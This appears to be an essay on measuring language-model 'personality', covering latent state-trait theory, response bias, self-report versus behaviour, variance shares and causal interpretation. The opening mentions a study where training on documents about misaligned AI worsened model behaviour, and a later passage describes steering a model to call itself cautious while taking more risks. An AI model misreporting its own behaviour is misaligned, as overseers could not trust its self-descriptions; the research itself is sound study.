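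OpenAI had less success with training on documents. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, training on documents about misaligned AI made a model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents. The effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. It also didn't extend to more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour, where models trained on documents about aligned AI scored about the same as those trained on documents about misaligned AI.

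### A person who changes over time

The revised latent state-trait theory can describe these results with its concept of the "person-at-time-t". If the weights are the person, fine-tuning is an experience that changes the person and may change the trait. The state residuals then measure how far the state in each situation departs from the new trait.

How much the trait changes depends on how far the effect of training spreads to other subjects. A model might score 2 for flattery in every context and then, after fine-tuning, score 4 on medical questions, which make up 5% of its conversations. If its scores on other subjects stay at 2, its trait rises only to 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 4 = 2.1. If the flattery carries over fully to those subjects, its trait rises to 4. A researcher who asked only medical questions would record the same 2-point increase in both cases.

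The effect of an update can also depend on earlier training, which fits the theory's principle that there is no person without a past. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the values they were supposed to have, then gave them ordinary alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on first.

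If someone has kept the old weights, researchers can retest a model as it was before the change, which they can't do with a person. They can give both versions the same questions on the same day, which rules out a change in the test or the system prompt as the cause of any difference. If they know the date of an update, they can estimate a separate trait level for each version, as Geiser, Griffin and Shiffman did for smokers before and after quitting. But if a provider changes its model without announcing it, a researcher with only two test dates can't tell new weights from a temporary change in the system prompt.

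## How much of the stable part is a habit of answering?

Suppose a model answers 4 out of 5 to "I am talkative" and also 4 out of 5 to "I am quiet". If it repeats both answers in a hundred fresh conversations, its scores are perfectly consistent. But the answers contradict each other, so the consistency shows a tendency to agree rather than how talkative the model is.

A response bias is a tendency to answer toward one end of the scale, or to pick one labelled option, whatever the question asks. Suppose that, on a five-point scale, one model answers 4 to both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", and another answers 2 to both. On a questionnaire made up only of statements like "I am talkative", the first model would score 4 and the second 2, so the first would seem far more talkative. If we add statements like "I am quiet" and reverse their ratings, both models average 3.

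Latent state-trait theory doesn't prevent this mistake by itself. It defines the latent trait as an expected score, so on the one-sided questionnaire the two models do have latent traits of 4 and 2. A response bias is a method effect, but an analysis can separate it from the trait only if the bias affects some scores differently from others. If both halves of a test contain only forward items, where agreement indicates more of the trait, the bias shifts both halves in the same direction on every occasion, so the analysis counts it as trait variance.

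### Splitting an answer into trait and bias

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, measured how much of the difference between models comes from response bias. They describe each answer as

answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's trait and b is the bias. The sign k is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reversed one, so the trait moves the two kinds of answer in opposite directions and the bias moves them in the same direction. If F is the average answer to the forward items and R the average answer to the reversed ones, before any recoding, then the estimates are

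θ = m + (F − R)/2

b = (F + R)/2 − m

The model that answers 4 to everything has an F and an R of 4, so its trait is 3 and its bias is +1. A person who answers 4 to "I am talkative" and 2 to "I am quiet" has a trait of 4 and no bias.

The averages F and R correlate negatively when respondents differ mainly in the trait, because those with a high F have a low R, and positively when respondents differ mainly in bias. If trait and bias are unrelated and the averages contain little noise, bias accounts for (1 + r)/2 of the variance between respondents, where r is the correlation between F and R.

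### Fifty-six models and 20,993 people

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 models and compared the results with existing answers from 20,993 people. Forty-six had publicly available weights, with 1 to 70 billion parameters each. The other ten were commercial models, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok. They presented each item in a fresh conversation at temperature 0, and 40 to 60% of the items for each trait were reversed.

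For neuroticism, the correlation between F and R was −0.82 in people and +0.68 in models. Bias therefore accounts for (1 − 0.82)/2 = 9% of the variance between people and (1 + 0.68)/2 = 84% of the variance between models. Across the five traits, bias accounts for 9 to 16% of the variance between people and 81 to 90% between models. Five of the models chose the same number for all 300 items. Without them, the correlations were between 0.55 and 0.74, so bias still accounts for about 78 to 87% of the variance between models.

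These percentages don't mean that bias causes 81 to 90% of the differences in published personality scores, because reversed items cancel much of it. If a proportion p of the items are reversed, the equation gives an expected scale score of θ + (1 − 2p)b after recoding. With the neuroticism figures for models, and ignoring noise, the bias then accounts for these shares of the variance in scores:

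| Reversed items | Share due to bias |
|---|---|
| None | 84% |
| 16 of 44, the overall proportion in the Big Five Inventory | 28% |
| 27 of 60, as in this neuroticism scale | 5% |
| Half | 0% |

A balanced questionnaire therefore removes most of the bias from the score if the bias is equally strong on both kinds of item, but it can't create differences in the trait. The models' trait estimates clustered near the midpoint of the scale, so little difference between the models remained once the bias had cancelled.

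Bias fell with capability, but only weakly among the open models. Their bias size had a correlation of between −0.14 and −0.25 with the logarithm of parameter count, which was not significant for any trait. Commercial models were less biased. Their typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. F and R still correlated positively across the ten commercial models, though less strongly than across the open models, and ten is too few for a precise estimate.

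Meyer and colleagues also compared the models with the average of all the people, which removes the random noise in individual answers. Even the commercial models were consistently more biased than this average. But the comparison is too favourable to people, because averaging thousands of respondents also cancels real biases that run in opposite directions.

### Reliability that depends on the wording

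The second part of the study used 24 instruments on risk-taking that 1,507 people had previously completed. Most were questionnaires, but some were behavioural tasks, such as choosing between two lotteries. In a task, the equivalent of a reversed item is a problem where the labels of the risky and safe lotteries are swapped. A model that always chooses option B looks adventurous or cautious depending on whether B is the risky lottery.

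Researchers often judge a scale by whether its items agree with one another, usually measured by Cronbach's alpha, with values above 0.7 conventionally considered acceptable. On scales with few or no reversed items, the models' alphas were between 0.85 and 0.96. On balanced scales, the average correlation between items fell to about zero, and one behavioural task had an alpha of −0.52. Across all 29 instruments, the higher the proportion of reversed items, the lower the models' average correlation between items tended to be (r = −0.95). This relationship was weaker in people (r = −0.41).

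The equation predicts this result for respondents who differ mainly in bias. Their answers to forward items rise and fall together, as they would if they reflected a common trait, but after recoding they move in the opposite direction from the answers to reversed items. Meyer and colleagues found this pattern in all ten ways they presented the questions, including when earlier items were visible and when the whole response scale was reversed.

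Training models to please users doesn't easily explain the bias, because some models leaned toward high ratings and others toward low ones. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports a similar split on logic questions, where some models strongly favoured "yes" and others "no". Within one questionnaire, a model's bias was stable in direction and size, but it was less similar between questionnaires and behavioural tasks. So the bias seems to be a lasting product of the weights, but it depends on how the researcher asks.

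### Do the answers have the structure of human personality?

Factor analysis finds groups of items whose scores rise and fall together and treats each group as the effect of one underlying factor. In people, Big Five questionnaires produce roughly five such groups. If models have the same traits, their answers should form the same groups.

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 answer a Big Five questionnaire as 100 personas. None of the models' answers reproduced the questionnaire's five groups of items. In GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, forward and reversed items didn't even separate clearly. On another questionnaire, answered without personas, all three models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. This bias toward agreeing, converted to the b in the equation above, was 0.3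 points for GPT-4 and 0.75 for the other two.

In *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) compared answers from 365 people with about 400 sets of answers from each of three GPT models. They first tested whether the answers fit the six-factor structure that the questionnaire's designers intended. For GPT-3.5, the analysis produced impossible correlations above 1, and for GPT-4 it found no solution. They had to exclude GPT-4 Turbo because it gave the same answer to some items every time.

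Neither study tests whether differences between models have the same structure as differences between people. The personas in the first show how one model plays different people. In the second, every set of answers from a model came from the same weights and instructions, so the sets differed only through random sampling and the temperature setting. In latent state-trait terms, that variation is mostly error, and there is no reason for error to form six personality factors. The human answers also fitted the intended structure only moderately well. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) similarly argues that such tests are a poor standard for models because human samples often fail them.

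Plisiecki and colleagues compared 50 models on 45 questionnaires. A single component accounted for 47.1% of the variance in the questionnaire scores, and 32 of the 45 scores had a correlation with it above 0.5 or below −0.5. Supposedly separate tests of empathy, mindfulness and emotional control were therefore measuring much the same difference between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro were near opposite ends of this component, so it doesn't simply reflect which company made a model.

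Models with high scores on the component agreed more with some items and less with others, so the component isn't just a tendency to agree. These models were more willing to endorse statements about inner experience and less inclined to give socially desirable answers. But inner experience, social desirability and four other properties of the items together explained only 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items were related to the component.

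A model can also represent how human traits are related without having those traits. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026), a small Qwen model's internal representations of traits were arranged much as people's judgements of one another are. A model could use this information about people to play a character, but its answers about itself needn't follow the same structure.

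### A questionnaire written for language models

Perhaps models do badly on these tests because the items are about parties and moods. Juan Manuel Contreras tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. Contreras wrote 300 items about what chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or giving more background than the user wanted. Twenty-five models answered every item 30 times in fresh conversations. Contreras kept 100 items, which formed five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

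This questionnaire is excellent by the usual standards. Correlations between runs were at least 0.965, and each factor had an alpha of at least 0.93. Response bias was also small, with forward and recoded reversed items differing by at most 0.22 points. That result is less certain for boldness and verbosity, because few of their reversed items passed the selection.

Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to 20 everyday prompts. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the replies on the same five qualities, and three language models rated all of them. These are the correlations across the 25 models:

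| Factor | Self-report and human ratings | Human ratings and ratings by models |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.51 |

On every factor, the human ratings agreed more closely with the ratings by models than with the models' self-reports.

Human and model raters largely agreed on which models were guarded, but the models' self-descriptions didn't match those ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as almost two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Even for verbosity, the confidence interval for this match included zero (−0.18 to 0.70), and self-reported verbosity hardly predicted the number of words in a reply (0.12).

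Noise in the human ratings can't account for all of this, because even with that noise an accurate self-report could have reached correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. The 20 prompts may have given models too little opportunity to show some of the qualities. People's self-reports also predict behaviour poorly. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) cites correlations of about 0 to 0.20 between questionnaires and behavioural measures of the same quality.

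Contreras also wrote some items as scenarios, in which the model chose one of four responses. Models' scores on these items were almost unrelated to their scores on the ordinary statements, with a mean correlation of −0.07. An analysis of the statements alone would attribute nearly all their stable variance to a trait, although almost none of it carried over to the scenarios.

### Questionnaires and generated text

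Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, compared questionnaires with the text that models are likely to write. They took 104 real requests for advice or information, each with five possible replies. Ratings from 681 people had shown which replies went with which values and Big Five traits. They calculated how likely each of eight open models was to write each reply, and used these probabilities to rank the values and traits within each model.

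Two questionnaires about values gave similar rankings, with an average correlation of 0.74, and two about the Big Five correlated at 0.77. The correlations between questionnaires and replies were only 0.28 to 0.31 for values and 0.11 to 0.26 for the Big Five. A correlation between rankings of only five traits is very imprecise, and the results for single models ranged from −0.80 to 0.90. But the replies contain relevant information, since people's questionnaire scores predicted which replies they found similar to their own thinking.

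The wording of the questionnaires may explain part of the models' consistency. The models could easily recognize which trait an item was about, and when the researchers made the trait less obvious, the answers to items on the same trait became less consistent.

Researchers can also change a model's self-reports and behaviour largely separately by altering its internal activations. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) added directions to the activations of four small open models. Directions based on descriptions of risk-taking people changed the models' self-reports in 31 of 40 tests and their choices in none of 40. Those based on a model's own risky choices changed its behaviour in all 16 tests but had little effect on self-report. By combining the two kinds, the researchers could make a model describe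 itself as cautious while it took more risks.

The behavioural directions didn't represent a general taste for risk either. A direction from a card game kept only about 7% of its effect in a balloon-pumping game, and the same was true in reverse.

### Would better tests and stronger models solve the problem?

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) compares giving human personality tests to models to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, although the robot has no pulse. On this view, the poor results come from using human tests, and tests designed for models should do better.

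Researchers can largely correct for response bias, either by balancing items so that it cancels or by using designs that estimate it separately. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open models rate over 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how arousing or how moral a word is, with five repeats. They separated each model's general tendency to rate high or low from its reactions to particular words. These reactions accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, far more than chance would produce. Stable differences between models therefore remain after the bias is removed, but nobody has yet shown that these differences predict behaviour.

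Contreras's results show the limits of the argument, because that questionnaire had suitable items and little measurable bias, yet barely predicted behaviour. Observing behaviour directly works better. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recorded 18 models doing 86 everyday tasks and classified 23 habits, such as whether a model asks questions before answering. It built one profile of each model from half the tasks and another from the rest. A profile's closest match came from the same model 90% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance.

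Stronger models, such as the commercial ones in the 56-model study, are less prone to response bias, but balanced items don't remove every distortion. A model that always gives the socially desirable answer will agree that it is kind and deny that it is cruel, and this tendency appears as a trait in the equation. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, 2024) found that the tendency was larger in the more recent models of the time and shifted GPT-4's answers by 1.20 human standard deviations.

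*AgentHabit* is a more current test, in which 14 of the models also described their own habits. Their answers matched their most common behaviour on 50.9% of the 23 habits, against 33.3% for random choices. In two families, the larger models described their habits more accurately. Claude Opus 5 was right on 56.5% and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 34.8%, while GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 65.2% and the smaller Luna on 47.8%. In the Qwen and Gemma families, however, the smallest model had the highest score. Each habit is worth 4.3 percentage points, so several of these differences amount to only three or four habits. A model could also do better than random guessing by describing a typical chatbot, without any information about how it differs from the others.

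## What does a variance share say about the weights?

The trait share depends on how much models differ, so a disposition that all of them have to the same degree doesn't contribute to it. A test can therefore predict behaviour well, contain no response bias, and still give a trait share of zero for a disposition that training built into every model.

### Four polite models

Suppose four companies train their chatbots to be polite, and people rate the replies from 1 to 5. In every context, each chatbot gets a 5 in 80% of runs and a 4 in the other 20%. Its latent trait is therefore its average score, 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 4 = 4.8, and its scores have a variance of 0.16.

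All four models have a latent trait of 4.8, so the variance between them is zero, and so is the trait share. No context changes the expected score, so the state share is also zero, and chance accounts for all the variance. But the weights still produce the politeness, and the same models might have averaged 2.8 before this training.

A low share can easily lead to the wrong label. In their study of Reddit users, Harry and colleagues class a scale as "state-dominant" if its ICC is below 0.30. By this rule, politeness would be state-dominant in four models that are equally polite everywhere.

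The shared politeness appears only in the overall mean of the scores, which isn't a variance component. Shared reactions count as variance between words or contexts, rather than between models. When Kriegmair and Wulff had models rate words, their equation included a term for the consensus about each word, which counts as variance between words. Similarly, if training made every model gentler when a user mentions a funeral, an analysis would count this as context variance. The context share therefore partly reflects what the weights have in common.

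A share of variance is also not a share of any single answer. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, use height as an example. Genes may account for 90% of the variation in people's height, but this doesn't mean that 90% of any one person's height is genetic. Similarly, a trait share of 80% doesn't mean that the weights produced 80% of a polite reply.

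### Which models are in the sample?

Suppose a fifth, blunter model joins the group and gets a 3 in 80% of runs and a 2 in the rest, for an average of 2.8. The mean of the five models is then 4.4, and the variance between them is (4 × 0.4² + 1.6²) / 5 = 0.64. The trait share rises from zero to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.16) = 80%, although the four polite models behave as before.

| Models in the sample | Variance between models | Trait share |
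|---|---|---|
| Four polite models | 0 | 0% |
| Four polite models and a blunt one | 0.64 | 80% |
| These five and three more versions of the blunt model | 1.00 | 86% |
| These five and ten more versions of one polite model | 0.25 | 61% |

In the last two rows, the extra versions behave just like the models they came from, so the share changes only because the researcher counts one family several times. Treating these versions as independent would also make the estimate look more precise than it is.

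Each polite model has a latent trait of 4.8 in every row because the trait is an average of the model's own scores. A standardised score also depends on the scores of others. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, argues that a position on a psychological scale such as IQ only locates a person relative to a population. Someone one standard deviation above average can fall to the average by changing, or because everyone else improves. Contreras found that Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as almost two standard deviations less guarded than the average of 25 particular models. The same answers could give a very different figure in another group.

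Those 25 models came from only 17 developers. To see how much this mattered, Contreras repeated the factor analysis, leaving out one developer at a time. Most of the factor structure stayed the same. But without OpenAI's four models, the similarity between the new and old verbosity factors fell to 0.61, below the 0.95 needed to count them as equivalent.

The name of the company that released a model is an imperfect guide to the model's ancestry. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes tests that compare models' weights directly. It examines 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture, which belong to only six family trees, each made up of a model trained from scratch and its fine-tuned descendants. The tests also showed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, was not independent of Meta's Llama 2-70B.

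If the weights are private, researchers can try to infer ancestry from what models write. PhyloLM, a method adapted from genetics, treats each prompt as a gene and the first four characters of a model's output as its variant of that gene. It uses these variants to calculate a genetic distance between models, as biologists do for populations. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares these distances for 30 models with another measure of how differently models generate text. The two methods ranked pairs of models differently, so a correction for ancestry would depend on which method was used.

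Related models may also react to context in similar ways. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) ranks adjectives by their effect on different models. The rankings for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o-mini correlated at 0.44, while those for models from different families were barely correlated. A sample with many related models could therefore make reactions to context look more universal than they are.

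Researchers can avoid some of these problems by limiting their conclusions to the models they tested. Kishore recommends treating a specific set of models as fixed rather than as a random sample from a larger population. This suits most studies of commercial chatbots, because researchers don't choose the chatbots at random. A small set still needs a baseline, because chance will produce some differences between the averages of even the four polite models. Hung simulated as many models as the real study included, because the number of models affects how well an analysis can separate the components.

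### Differences between models and variation within one

A pattern in the differences between models may not hold within any one model. The same is true of people. In *A manifesto on psychology as idiographic science*, Molenaar (2004) argued that psychology had studied how people differ and neglected how each individual varies.

Molenaar restated the argument in *On the Relation between Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Approaches* (2015), using a box of scores with one axis for people, one for variables and one for occasions. A slice with many people on one occasion shows how people differ, while a slice with one person on many occasions shows how that person varies. Results carry over from one slice to the other only if the process is ergodic. For normally distributed scores, this requires that the process doesn't change over time and that every person follows exactly the same statistical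 model. Otherwise, he argues, the two kinds of result have no lawful relation.

Hamaker and Schuurman (2025), in *Ergodicity in psychology*, explain that following the same statistical model, a condition for ergodicity, includes having the same average over time. Any real trait variance therefore violates this condition. If a study finds stable differences between language models in their average warmth, the process isn't ergodic across those models.

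The two kinds of result can even point in opposite directions. Borsboom and Haslbeck (2024), in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, use the example of typing. People who type faster usually make fewer errors, because good typists are both fast and accurate. But if we force one person to type faster, that person will make more errors.

Here is an invented example with three chatbots:

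| | Context 1 | Context 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 words, warmth 3 | 200 words, warmth 2 | 150 words, warmth 2.5 |
| Model B | 200 words, warmth 4 | 300 words, warmth 3 | 250 words, warmth 3.5 |
| Model C | 300 words, warmth 5 | 400 words, warmth 4 | 350 words, warmth 4.5 |

Across the models' averages, every extra 100 words goes with one more point of warmth, but within each model it goes with one point less. A factor analysis of the averages would treat length and warmth as signs of the same trait, and a user who relied on it would wrongly expect model A's longest replies to be its warmest. The same caution applies to Contreras's five factors and to the single large component that Plisiecki and colleagues found, since both describe differences between models.

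The conditions are easier to meet for models than for people when each score comes from a fresh conversation with a copy of the same model. The copies have the same weights, so with the same settings and the same mix of contexts, they follow the same statistical model. A thousand fresh conversations with a thousand copies should give the same distribution of scores as a thousand with one copy, until the provider changes something. This wouldn't hold for successive answers in one long conversation, where a persona may gradually fade.

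### What repeated tests of one model can show

Someone who wants to know about one model can test it directly and estimate its average and spread over a stated set of contexts. Suppose a researcher draws 10 contexts at random from a product's conversations and runs the model 20 times in each. Its expected scores in different contexts have a standard deviation of 0.5, and runs from the same context have a standard deviation of 0.3. The standard error of the overall average, which is its typical sampling error, is

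√(0.5²/10 + 0.3²/200) = 0.16

Running the model 1,000 times in each context would still leave a standard error of 0.16. Testing 40 contexts five times each takes the same 200 runs as the original study but halves the error to 0.08. The researcher could then report, for example, that the model averages 4.0 in this product and that contexts typically shift its score by about half a point. For each polite model, the researcher would report an average of 4.8 and no effect of context, which is much more informative than a trait share of zero.

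A state variance from a group study can't replace tests of one model. If context never changes three models' scores and a fourth model has a state variance of 0.8, the average is 0.2, which doesn't describe any of them. But tests of one model can't show whether 4.0 is high for a chatbot, and their results apply only to the kinds of context tested.

### From a stable difference to a cause

Even a trait share near 100% wouldn't identify a cause inside the network, because a latent trait is a conditional expectation, the average score given the weights. *A theory of states and traits* defines both entirely in terms of probability theory. Harry and Feng likewise note that their results for simulated people don't depend on how the language model works inside.

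Three chatbots could each average 4.8 for very different reasons, and the scores alone would show the same trait in all three. One might have a single internal feature that makes all its replies polite. Another might have hundreds of unrelated habits, such as thanking people for corrections and apologising for delays. In the third, the weights might produce blunt replies that the provider's software rewrites before anyone sees them.

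Borsboom and colleagues defend a causal reading of psychological traits, but only for differences between people. We can say that differences in intelligence cause differences in test scores. The claim that Einstein's intelligence caused his answers is much harder to defend, because the usual statistical model gives him one fixed position, and "a constant cannot be a cause". They describe how Einstein might continue the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, and general intelligence isn't one of the steps. He reads the numbers, tries some rules and notices that each number is the sum of the previous two.

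This objection also applies to some research on language models. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* uses "common-cause coupling" for links between self-report and behaviour that arise because a stable state of the model shapes both. But its correlations were all within one model, so the weights were constant and could only determine how the two measures changed with something that varied, such as the system prompt.

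Borsboom and colleagues are nevertheless realists about traits. They argue that it makes no sense to estimate a trait unless it has a true value that the estimate could miss. If a trait were only a name for a total score, every new set of questions would define a new trait, and we couldn't ask whether two tests measure the same one. A realist can add that stable differences need an explanation. Shao and colleagues found that a model's profile shifted between Chinese and English but remained recognisable, which would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

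I agree that such differences need an explanation, but for language models the weights already provide one. Stable behaviour in people suggests that something unobserved has persisted, whereas in a model we know that the weights have. Fixed weights would give repeatable scores even if the model had no general disposition, so repeatability isn't evidence that a score reflects a single trait.

The alternative is that the score summarises many separate properties. Borsboom and colleagues contrast dominance with socioeconomic status. Psychologists usually assume that a dominant personality leads someone to agree with several statements about controlling others. Socioeconomic status instead summarises things like income and education, so a pay rise increases someone's status without giving them a degree. A chatbot's politeness could be a single underlying property, like dominance, or a summary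 of several, like status.

Correlations between scores may not show whether chatbots fall into distinct types or differ by degree. Borsboom and colleagues cite a mathematical result that six distinct types of people can produce the same covariances as five continuous traits. Contreras's five factors could therefore, in principle, reflect six kinds of chatbot, with similar training within each kind, rather than five qualities that every chatbot has to some degree.

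### Changing the weights and the contexts separately

A more direct test of the mapping would change the weights while holding the contexts fixed, and then change the contexts while holding the weights fixed. Researchers could train several versions of an open model to be blunter. They would also need control versions with the same amount of training on unrelated text, since any training may change a model's manner. All the versions would then go through the same conversations, with the same system prompts, sampling settings and raters.

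Here are two possible outcomes of the training:

| Context | Original weights | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding task | 4.8 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Request for comfort | 4.6 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Hostile exchange | 4.4 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Average | 4.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

If the contexts are equally common, both versions have a latent trait one point below the original. But only version 1 fits the idea that the weights set a general level and the context moves the score around it. In version 2, training changed only the reaction to hostility. Comparing the contexts within each column shows how far context moves the score when the weights are fixed. The researchers should also test each version again in a fresh conversation, to check that the effect of the hostile exchange disappears.

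To test whether politeness is a single disposition, researchers could train a model to stop thanking people and measure whether it also apologises less or criticises more harshly. If these behaviours change too, but not in the control versions, a common cause becomes more plausible. If only the thanking stops, politeness is more like socioeconomic status, which is a summary of separate things.

The same approach can detect a disposition that all current models share. Comparing one of the four polite chatbots with its earlier version would show the rise from 2.8 to 4.8, even though the four don't differ from one another.

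Some fine-tuning experiments already use parts of this design. Zhao and colleagues, for example, tested two sets of weights under three system prompts, but for only one behaviour. Outsiders can only compare successive releases of most commercial models. A new release may differ from the last in many parts of its training, and the provider may also have changed the hidden system prompt.
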